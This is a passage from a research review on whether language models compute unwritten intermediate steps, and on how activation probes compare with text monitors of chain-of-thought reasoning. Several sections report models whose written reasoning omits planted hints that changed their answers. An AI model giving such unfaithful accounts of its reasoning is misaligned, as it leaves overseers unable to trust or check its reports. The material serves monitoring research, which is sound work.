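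But being able to decode the bridge entity doesn't predict whether the model will answer correctly. For the same model, Biran and colleagues could decode it just as often, in 46% of cases, when the model knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. It appeared about three layers later in those cases, and they suspected that too few suitable layers remained for the second step. To test this, they took the state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, and reran the rest of the model. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers across six models. These figures are generous, because a question counts as corrected if any one of several hundred pairs of layers works, and the researchers had no way to pick the right pair in advance.

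Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing the bridge entity, "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

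This is strong evidence of an unwritten step. The prompt names neither state, and the swap leaves the word "Dallas" in place, so the new answer must come from an operation that takes a state and returns its capital. The circuit also contains a shortcut that runs alongside the two steps, so "Austin" doesn't depend entirely on "Texas".

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) ran a much larger substitution test on Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The prompt was "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Merin replaced the activations at the city's last token with those from a city in another country. In layers 4 to 12, this changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. Activations from another city in the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time, so the effect comes from the country, not the particular city.

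Merin then replaced only the part of the state that distinguishes the 25 countries, across three layers. The answer changed to the other capital in 79% of pairs, compared with 85% when the whole state was replaced. Replacing random directions or directions that encode the city's name changed none of the answers.

A simple classifier could also read the country at the last prompt token, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards, about as well as at the city's token. But replacing the whole state at the last prompt token changed at most 5% of answers up to layer 20, and changed all of them at layer 24, after the model had found the capital. The country is therefore present at both tokens, but the model uses the one at the city's token. A probe can't show which one the model uses, which is a problem for studies that read only the last prompt token.

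### When the sub-answer appears in a sum

Kudo and colleagues asked when a model derives an intermediate value in arithmetic. In their main task, the question is "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?", and the chain of thought restates each equation before solving it: "b = 2 + 3, b = 5, a = 1 + b, a = 1 + 5, a = 6". They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training set. They counted a value as derived once a probe in any layer could predict it with more than 90% accuracy.

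Before the chain of thought, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B predicted the sub-answer b with 50.5% accuracy and the final answer with 17.9%. During the chain, accuracy rose to 95–100%. Kudo and colleagues tested nine models on this task, and none passed the threshold before it began to write. Accuracy for b ranged from 29% to 67%. For the final answer, the probes for five of the nine models had the same accuracy, 17.8%, which suggests that those probes had learned only to guess the most common digit.

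Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models haven't derived the answer when they finish reading the question, and work out each sub-answer as they write. Putting the equation for the sub-answer first made little difference. This fits what Xu and colleagues found on Parity, where the probe's accuracy stayed at about chance until the model reached the last digit.

Another experiment replaced activations with those from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the activations at "b = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the 5 in the chain of thought, while changing them at the restated equation did have an effect. So the activations at the question's equation are not needed to produce the written 5. But the experiment would give the same result if the model had computed 5 while reading the question and then computed it again from the restated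 equation.

Another of their tasks adds an equation that the answer doesn't depend on, such as "c = 4 + 5". The probe never predicted c well, and Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model skips values it doesn't need. Before the chain of thought, though, the probe predicted the unnecessary c almost as accurately as the necessary b (43.7% compared with 47.7%). For the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, it predicted c slightly better than b. Accuracies of around 50% may therefore be weak evidence that the model has worked on the question, and the probe may be relying on the digits in each equation.

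When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, neither value passed the 90% threshold anywhere. Kudo and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't represent sub-answers when they fail. But the model answered only 77.8% of these problems correctly, so the correct final digit could hardly have been readable from its internal states much more often than that.

### A digit that ordinary probes miss

Merin argues that a probe's success or failure doesn't settle whether a model computed a value. The simplest test case is a digit that the model could have copied from the question without computing anything.

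An ordinary probe reading the last prompt token is bad at finding such a digit. Merin tried this on grade-school word problems in four models, two of them looped. Chance accuracy was 0.10, and a probe tested on unfamiliar kinds of problem scored 0.12 to 0.27. Even after about 45,000 training questions, the best accuracy was 0.52, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The other layers of that model reached at most 0.29.

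However, the digit is present in the models' internal states. Merin made ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit. Researchers call prompts that differ in a single token minimal pairs. Merin then subtracted the average of the ten states from each one and trained a probe on the differences. The probe read the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the models and 0.92 to 0.97 in the fourth, Ouro-1.4B.

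To see why the subtraction helps, suppose the state were a single number. As the digit goes from 0 to 9, one question gives values from 50.0 to 50.9 and another gives values from 20.3 to 21.2. The digit 6 produces 50.6 in one and 20.9 in the other, which share nothing a probe could use to identify the digit. Subtracting each question's average, 50.45 and 20.75, gives 0.15 for both. In Ouro-1.4B, the differences within a set of ten copies are only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. The method needs other versions of the same question, so it can't forecast anything for a new one, but it does show that the information is present.

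A probe may also succeed when the model has not computed the step. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches", and varied the number. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the irrelevant digit with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00, and a colour word in the same sentence with 0.99 to 1.00. Changing the number almost never changed the start of the model's answer. If every input leaves a trace at the last prompt token, a probe that outputs 5 may be combining traces of the 2 and the 3 itself, rather than reading a result the model computed.

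The problems that Kudo and colleagues used are less affected than word problems, because they all share one format and have little other variation that could make a digit hard to read. On bare additions, an ordinary probe reads both numbers almost perfectly. But when Merin repeated their experiment, an ordinary probe at the last prompt token read one of the two digits in b's equation with an accuracy of only 0.59, while minimal pairs gave 1.00. A digit printed in the question would therefore have failed the 90% threshold at that position. The same probe read the digit accurately at the end of the equation itself.

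### Separating the 5 from its inputs

Merin's protocol tests whether a state holds a computed value. For b = 3 + 2, the first step is to vary both digits while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

A state that contains only copies of the digits x and y has the form f(x) + g(y). A linear probe on such a state can't do better than a linear probe that receives the two digits directly, so Merin uses the second probe's accuracy as a "copy ceiling". In most of the tests, the target is the remainder when b is divided by 5, which a linear probe can't always predict from the separate digits. If a probe on the activations beats the ceiling, the model has combined the digits in some way.

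That isn't enough to show addition, because the product of the digits, or almost any other mixture of them, would also beat the ceiling. Merin therefore compares 3 + 2 with 3 − 2. A state that holds b should follow the sum in the first problem and the difference in the second. After removing what the separate digits explain, Merin measures the share of the remaining variation that the sum and the difference each explain. With $S_+$ for these shares on addition problems and $S_-$ on subtraction problems,

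$$D_+ = S_+(\text{sum}) - S_+(\text{diff}), \qquad D_- = S_-(\text{diff}) - S_-(\text{sum}), \qquad I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

If a state favours differences regardless of the problem, this preference raises $D_-$ and lowers $D_+$ by the same amount, so it cancels. Passing requires both $D$ values to be positive and $I$ to be at least 0.30 times $N$, the average share that the correct result explains.

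In one set of word problems, when the problem required addition, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and the difference explained 0.4%. When it required subtraction, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference explained 0.8%. In percentage points, this gives $D_+$ = 0.2, $D_-$ = 0.7, $I$ = 0.45 and $N$ = 0.7, so the ratio $I/N$ is about 0.64 and the state passes.

The threshold of 0.30 comes from simulations. Merin built 420 sets of artificial activations that contained copies of the digits and a generic mixture of them, but no term for the sum or the difference. The highest ratio in any set was 0.19.

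The last test is whether the model uses the value. Merin takes a second problem with a different b and replaces only the part of the state that varies with b:

$$h \leftarrow h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

Here $h'$ is the state from the second problem, and the columns of $U$ are directions that distinguish the values of b. Merin first removes from $U$ the directions that encode the copied digits, because otherwise the edit might just turn the 3 into a 4. The value counts as used if the edit changes the output at least 10 percentage points more often than a random edit of the same kind. It counts as unused if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 2 points. Any other result is unclear.

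### Misleading edits to part of a state

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that replacing part of a state can change the output by activating something the model wasn't using. Replacing the whole state doesn't carry this risk.

Suppose a state has two entries. The first differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second can change the output, but it's 0 for both prompts. The state is (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Replacing B's whole state with A's has no effect, since only the ignored entry changes. But replacing only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns B's state into (0, 1). The second entry is no longer 0, so the output changes. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the diagonal direction carries the difference between the prompts.

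Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a task where a model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that replacing the component along it has the desired effect on the output. The direction was in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier research, contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that many feed-forward layers are likely to contain such directions and that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. They also describe a case in which the same search found a direction that the model did use.

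In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Editing part of a state often has a larger effect than editing the whole. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example above, the diagonal (1, 1) changes the second entry by +1, the perpendicular direction (1, −1) changes it by −1, and the whole state changes it by 0. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the effect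 of the whole state instead of making the effect as large as possible, most of the excess disappeared.

They recommend the whole-state edit as a reference because it involves no training. Merin's tests include a whole-state edit as a control, and the directions in $U$ were found by averaging over problems, not by searching for large effects. In the city experiment, the partial edit changed 79% of answers and the whole-state edit changed 85%, so the partial edit had no excess effect to explain.

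### Trying the protocol on known cases

The protocol found no hidden 5, but it would also find none if it could never detect anything, so Merin tested it where the model certainly has the value. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write b in a chain of thought, replacing b's directions changed the written digit in 61% of pairs. Making the same edit at the digit itself, which the model reads four tokens later to compute a, changed a in 81% of pairs. Random edits changed neither digit in any pair. These cases are easy because the value is either the next token or already in the text.

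In a harder case, Merin trained five small transformers on a task with an intermediate value that the models never write but need eight tokens later. The edit detected use of the value in all five and produced no false positives in control models that didn't need it.

The addition-or-subtraction test did less well. Its original version, which compared probe accuracies, failed when b was the next token to be written, because a probe could then read even random functions of the two digits almost perfectly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the correct result from them. The version described above replaced it and passed on new problems in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It still gives an unclear result three tokens before the model writes b, so such a result isn't evidence that the value is absent. In the small transformers, it detected the value at every position, including those where nothing used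 it. A pass therefore shows that the value is present, but only the edit can show that the model uses it.

### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

Merin then tested Qwen2.5-7B on the problems from Kudo and colleagues. An ordinary probe decoded b before the chain of thought with 0.64 accuracy, somewhat higher than in the original study. Other simple tests also suggested an early sub-answer. The model combined the digits beyond the copy ceiling at both positions Merin examined, the end of b's equation and the last prompt token.

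However, the edits showed that most of what looked like an early 5 was the copied digit next to it. In a shorter format, where the model writes only "b = 5, a = 6", changing b's directions at the end of its equation changed the written b in 30% of pairs. This fell to 2% after Merin removed the copied digit from those directions. Changing only the copied digit changed the written b in 96% of pairs, as often as replacing the whole state did.

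The protocol can't determine whether models that write a chain of thought already hold the sub-answer. The addition-or-subtraction test was unclear at both positions, and the 2% was slightly more than random edits achieved. In the original format, replacing the whole state at either position never changed the written b in 40 pairs, but that format restates the equation, so the model doesn't need to remember an earlier result.

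### Direct answers

If the model has to answer immediately, it can't get the 5 from its own text. Merin's first experiment on direct answers was inconclusive because b and the final answer always changed together in those problems. Removing both the answer and the copied digits left only 35% to 54% of b's directions to edit. In two of the five small transformers, a similar edit that kept about a third of the directions missed a value the model was using.

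A better design uses pairs of problems with the same answer. In "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2", b is 5 and a is 6. In "a = 0 + b, b = 4 + 2", b and a are both 6. If the model passes the value of b separately from b's equation to the answer, then copying that value from the second problem into the first should give 1 + 6 = 7, which is the answer to neither problem.

Five tokens lie between b's equation and the token just before the answer: a semicolon, the "a" and "?" that end the question, and the "a" and "=" that start the answer line. Merin replaced the entire state at all five, in every layer. This requires no choice of directions, so it can't miss a value because of how the model encodes it. In a further experiment, the paired problems differed only in one digit of b's equation and had different answers. Replacing the states should therefore produce the second problem's answer whether they held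 a copied digit, the value of b or the finished answer. The table shows how often the answer changed as predicted, with 1,000 pairs for each of the two digits in b's equation.

| Activations replaced | Pairs with the same answer | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The digit that differs in b's equation | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
| All five tokens after the equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |
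| Only the "=" before the answer | – | 5.4–5.8% |
| The other four tokens | – | 1.1–2.0% |

The left column is good evidence that the model doesn't carry b by itself past the end of b's equation. The state at the equation's last token doesn't seem to contain much information about b either. When the two problems differed only in the earlier digit of b's equation (and in the number added to b), replacing that state gave the predicted answer in about 6% of pairs.

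The right column is harder to interpret. The 8% is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold Merin had set in advance for a positive result. It could come from a weakly represented answer, or from copied digits that matter only in combination with the number added to b. Most of the 8% comes from the "=", which is in the answer line, after the question. The "?" that ends the question contributes almost nothing.

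An ordinary probe can still read b at that "?", the last prompt token, with up to 0.58 accuracy, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value. But the answer doesn't depend on the state there, just as it didn't depend on the state at the end of the city prompt, where the country was readable. On these problems, the results agree with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the model hasn't derived the sub-answer by the end of the prompt, although their probe couldn't have shown which positions matter.

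The model seems to assemble a direct answer very late. The digits' tokens continue to affect the answer until around layer 23 of 28, and the answer becomes clearly readable just before the output at about the same depth. During those layers, the model might add 3 and 2 and then add 1, or it might use a memorised answer for each combination of three small digits, which would produce the same pattern without computing 5. Merin's experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. They cover one of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested, on one type of problem with single-digit numbers.

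### A hidden sum in a looped model

The word problems in the worked example above come from Merin's study of Ouro-1.4B. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the unwritten intermediate value is 60 and the answer is 47. Just before the model writes the last digit of the answer, its state passes the addition-or-subtraction test for the intermediate value. It still passes when Merin also accounts for the carrying and borrowing that can be inferred from the answer's first digit. This is the only unwritten arithmetic step in a pretrained language model that passed.

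The signal is faint, accounting for less than 1% of the remaining variation. Replacing it with the value from another problem changed the last digit to the predicted one in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random edits. This effect is too small to show that the model uses the signal but too large to rule it out, so the test is inconclusive before the model writes any of the answer.

Finding 60 in the model's state also has a more basic ambiguity, because 60 is both 30 + 30, which the model might have computed on its way to 47, and 47 + 13. A state that holds the finished answer and combines it with the last number in the question would therefore look the same. The two calculations always give the same number, so no probe for the value can separate these explanations. Merin looked for the sum at the end of the sentence about the extra 30 stickers, before the model had read the 13.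 The test was unclear there too. Replacing the whole state at the end of that sentence changed almost no answers, while replacing the second 30 itself changed 91%.

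## Internal readings compared with written reasoning

Merin ran thousands of edited prompts to look for one unwritten digit, and several tests still gave unclear results. Reading a chain of thought is far easier and requires no access to the activations. Several studies have examined both the activations and the written reasoning on the same questions, and their probes often find the model's answer, or the influence of a planted hint, before the text reveals it. However, the probe and the reader of the text rarely had the same information or training, so some of the gaps look larger than they are.

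### Three ways to find the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. Their easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options. The researchers cut the chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

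1. An attention probe reads the activations of all the tokens so far.
2. Forced answering ends the reasoning at that point, adds the opening of an answer, and records the probability that the model gives each letter.
3. A text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the partial reasoning, then names the option the model seems to favour or replies "N/A".

The attention probe learns a vector $q$ that scores every token, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the activations:

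$$\phi(X) = X^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(Xq)$$

Each row of $X$ is one token's activation vector from a chosen layer. A linear layer then turns the average into four probabilities. The best probe predicted R1's final choice on MMLU with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. A linear probe that reads one token at a time reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%. The linear probe apparently had to use the same weights at every position in a long text, so its low accuracy doesn't show that the last prompt token lacks information about the answer.

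On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. For one history question, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. At the start of R1's reasoning, the probe and forced answering were both wrong on 40% of the questions.

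Boppana and colleagues measured the lag by comparing how steeply the monitor's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rise. If the monitor's accuracy rose from 40% to 90% over the whole text and the probe's rose from 80% to 90%, the difference in slope would be roughly 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
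| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

*Reasoning Theater*, written mostly by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls reasoning "performative" when there is a large difference between the written text and the model's internal state. Goodfire's summary of the paper explains that the word describes this mismatch, not deception.

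The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS. A value near zero means only that the two curves rise together. On GPQA, the probe and forced answering were still somewhat ahead of the monitor.

Some of the lag comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess early. An "N/A" never matches the final answer, so caution increases the measured lag. These rules make sense for measuring when the text discloses a choice. But R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so another capable model could often predict its choice just by answering the question. The lag is therefore good evidence that the text discloses the answer late, but weaker evidence that a forecaster needs the activations.

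### The final answer or the next option

It is also somewhat unclear what such a probe detects. When a model discusses its options in turn, the activations just before it writes "B" must contain information about B. A probe that picks this up could appear to have found the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on the same activations, one for the option the model was about to mention and one for its final answer.

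The first experiment used synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Two probes made predictions from Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probe predicting which candidate the model would mention next was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The probe predicting the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer could be read from the activations only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before.

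On MMLU they found the reverse. Using the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues, they could read Qwen3-8B's final answer much more easily than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it does track the model's choice. But the readings come from throughout the reasoning, so the 79.8% figure doesn't show how early the probe could read the wrong answers.

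Han and colleagues changed the model, task, probe and positions at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. The difference would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that answers can be read early for recall questions but not for problems that take many steps.

An answer that a probe can read from a model's internal states may also differ from the one the model would give if it had to stop reasoning at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's preferred answer usually became stably correct only near the end of its reasoning, and warns against treating a probe's early confidence as a sign that the model has committed to an answer.

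### Planted hints

An explanation of a model's answer is hard to check, so some researchers introduce a known cause. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model answers A without a hint and B when the prompt hints at B, the hint changed its answer, and they call the response "motivated". The response is "aligned" if the model answers B both times and "resistant" if it answers A both times.

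The experiments tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with three kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an XML tag marking the supposedly correct choice, and an earlier answer presented as the model's own. For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the final answer, and judged whether the hint had changed the answer.

Probes applied after the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano did. Probes applied before the first token of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which had the full text.

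The second result covers only responses that ended up following the hint, and nobody knows which those will be before the model answers, so it is limited as a forecast. When the test also included responses that resisted the hint, the early probes had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, which is useful but well short of reliable.

The comparison also favours the probes in two ways. For the expert and XML hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed every response whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". That suits a study of hidden influence, but it leaves the monitor with the cases in which the text is least informative. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor, a small model called GPT-5-nano, had only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels might have done much better. For example, the text alone is enough to show that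 a hint almost certainly changed the answer when the model follows it to an obviously wrong option on an easy question.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a better idea of how much the full text leaves out. In 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its final response. Someone who read only the final response would have missed 55.4% of the cases that the reasoning acknowledged.

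Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how accurately a probe could identify the option the hint suggested. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle and 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer. Attention can retrieve the hint from the prompt at any time, so it was still available to the model when the probe's accuracy dipped. A monitor that read the internal state at a single token halfway through would have missed the hint.

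### Forecasts that reasoning barely changes

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster, has versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and about five news articles. The model reasons, answers and states a probability that it is right. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback. Sarfati and Boppana worked on both this study and *Reasoning Theater*.

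The researchers gave the larger model an empty reasoning section and the opening of an answer to see what it would answer without reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from another source. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

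Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. This fits the small gain in accuracy, but the answer still differed on a third of the questions. Some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs. Even at the lowest randomness setting, only 66% of the smaller model's reasoned responses to a question gave the most common answer. More importantly, forced answering, like Xu and colleagues' direct answers, shows only what the model can produce immediately.

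The study's best-known reduction in generated tokens, 30% to 47%, also comes from forced answering rather than a probe. The method takes the model's eight most likely immediate answers and calculates how spread out their probabilities are, much as Xu and colleagues did. A simple classifier uses this spread and three similar measures to decide whether the model should answer at once or reason first. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of full reasoning. The method needs the output probabilities but none of the internal activations.

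A probe on the smaller model gave more accurate confidence estimates than the probabilities the model stated, but it was no better at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758). The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the stated probabilities. For example, when the model stated about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. Probes that read the model's internal states at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so the reasoning added little to the ranking.

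The researchers then removed one news article at a time and checked whether the reasoning changed along with the forecast. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those, or 23%, the text changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt. The size of the change in a probe's output had a correlation of 0.57 with the size of the change in the stated probability, compared with 0.22 for the change in the text. (The first figure also includes a second experiment, described below.)

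Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong. The probe and the stated probability both estimate whether the forecast is right, so they should rise and fall together. The measure used to compare the texts counts overlapping words and characters, so it can't distinguish a more confident argument from a less confident one. A fairer test would hide the stated probability and ask a reader to estimate it from the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues also averaged only three responses per prompt, so some of the shifts above 0.05 may be due to chance.

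When the model was given a fake article instead, its written reasoning was much more informative. On 81% of 489 questions, the model accepted the fake evidence and cited it openly. It changed its forecast without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

### Access, cost and typical errors

A probe requires the model's activations, so outsiders can't build one for a closed model without the developer's help. It also requires labelled examples. These are easy to get if the label is the model's own final letter, as in *Reasoning Theater*. They were harder to get in the hint experiments, where the researchers had to run every question with and without a hint. A text monitor needs neither activations nor labels, but the model has to write out its reasoning and the developer has to disclose it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) includes models that reason without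 writing, so a text monitor can use only their answers.

A probe measures one variable that someone chose in advance, so it won't detect a hint unless someone trained it to. Written reasoning can include a consideration that nobody expected, and it gives an argument that a reader can check. Researchers have built tools that describe activations in sentences, which would combine the advantages of both, but the results so far are poor. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a linear probe found information about a hint in the activations, but none of three such tools turned it into text that a monitor could use. The tools also gave largely different descriptions of the same activations.

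Once trained, a probe takes little compute to run because it adds a small calculation to a forward pass that the model performs anyway. A text monitor needs a second language model to read the whole chain of thought. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists recent probes from OpenAI and for Google's Gemini, and describes systems in which a probe selects conversations for a more resource-intensive review. Those probes are meant to detect harmful use, not how a model reached an answer, but the same arrangement would work for monitoring reasoning.

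Probes can also shorten the reasoning itself. Xu and colleagues used theirs to skip reasoning on a few questions, while Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once the probe was 95% confident. These are the results that Goodfire reports:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
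| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The largest savings are on MMLU, but accuracy there falls by 3% to 5% of its original value. The GPQA test set had only 157 questions, so the result above 100% is probably due to chance.

Probes can fail on datasets they weren't trained on. The GPT-OSS probe, trained on MMLU, predicted only 50.7% of the model's choices on GPQA. Training can also fail. Han and colleagues' attention probe did not reliably learn to predict the next mention in their puzzles, although a simpler probe had predicted it with 96.6% accuracy at selected positions.

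Text monitors fail when the model leaves out what influenced it, or writes an argument that would look the same with or without that influence. Probes and text monitors fail for different reasons, so combining them may work better than choosing one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes comparing a strong reader of the visible text, a probe, and a monitor that uses both, a comparison that most of the studies above lack.

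### Text that helps without describing the computation

A model may still change an answer that a probe reads early. Boppana and colleagues asked R1 what a short program would print in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Anyone relying on the earlier reading would have predicted the wrong answer and missed the reason for the correction.

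Expressions of doubt in the text are also somewhat informative. In R1's MMLU responses, steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about half as common when the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout (2.0% of steps compared with 4.5%). But these steps didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence, so they are a better guide to whether the model was uncertain than to when it changed its answer.

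Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured how much the text influences the answer. After each reasoning step, they made the model answer and recorded the probability of the option it eventually chose:

$$c_i = P(A_f \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

Here $A_f$ is the final answer and $r_1$ to $r_i$ are the steps so far. A sequence such as 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 suggests that the reasoning follows an answer the model already favoured, while 0.20, 0.35, 0.90 suggests that the reasoning changed the answer. Like forced answering, this method uses only output probabilities.

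In tests of eight models on commonsense, analytical and science questions, models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning changed their initial answer in 65% of cases. The rate was 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning models changed answers from wrong to right more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

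The 65% may partly result from the method. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answering works poorly on small R1-trained models, perhaps because cutting off their reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. If so, some of the "initial answers" were closer to guesses than to real preferences. The probability also often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that the whole chain was necessary, but the probability could also have jumped because the last step states the answer.

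A flat sequence of internal readings doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, because the model may have considered an alternative and rejected it. Even when a model can answer without its reasoning, as Cox and colleagues' models usually could, a reader can still use the written reasoning to check whether the answer has a sound justification.

But text can help a model reach an answer without describing how the model reached it. A model may write "b = 5" and use that value to work out its answer, but the text doesn't show how the forward pass produced the 5 or what else in the prompt affected it.

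Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that written reasoning can influence a model's answer without reporting what caused it, and can report the cause without having much influence. They added a cue to the prompt, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. In some R1-trained models, the reasoning gradually raised the probability of the suggested answer but never mentioned the cue, a major cause of that answer. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the probability was high from the start and stayed there, even when the reasoning correctly named the cue as a cause.

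Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same separation across nine models and seven benchmarks. They applied the output table to activations at the end of each reasoning step and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. On 61.9% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The measure seems unstable. On one benchmark, agreement was 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version. It also can't detect an early commitment to a wrong answer, because it uses only the probability of the correct one.

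Their tests on the text itself are more convincing. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points when they replaced the text of steps during which the internal probability barely moved. It fell more when they replaced neighbouring or random steps. Much of the text after an apparent commitment was therefore unnecessary for the answer.

Li and colleagues also report that written reasoning tended to improve accuracy more when its timing matched the internal readings less closely, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. One planning benchmark accounts for much of this correlation, and the rank correlation, −0.25, could be due to chance. On that benchmark, an R1-trained model with 32 billion parameters was right 98.3% of the time, although the appearance of the answer in its text matched the internal reading on only 33% of steps.
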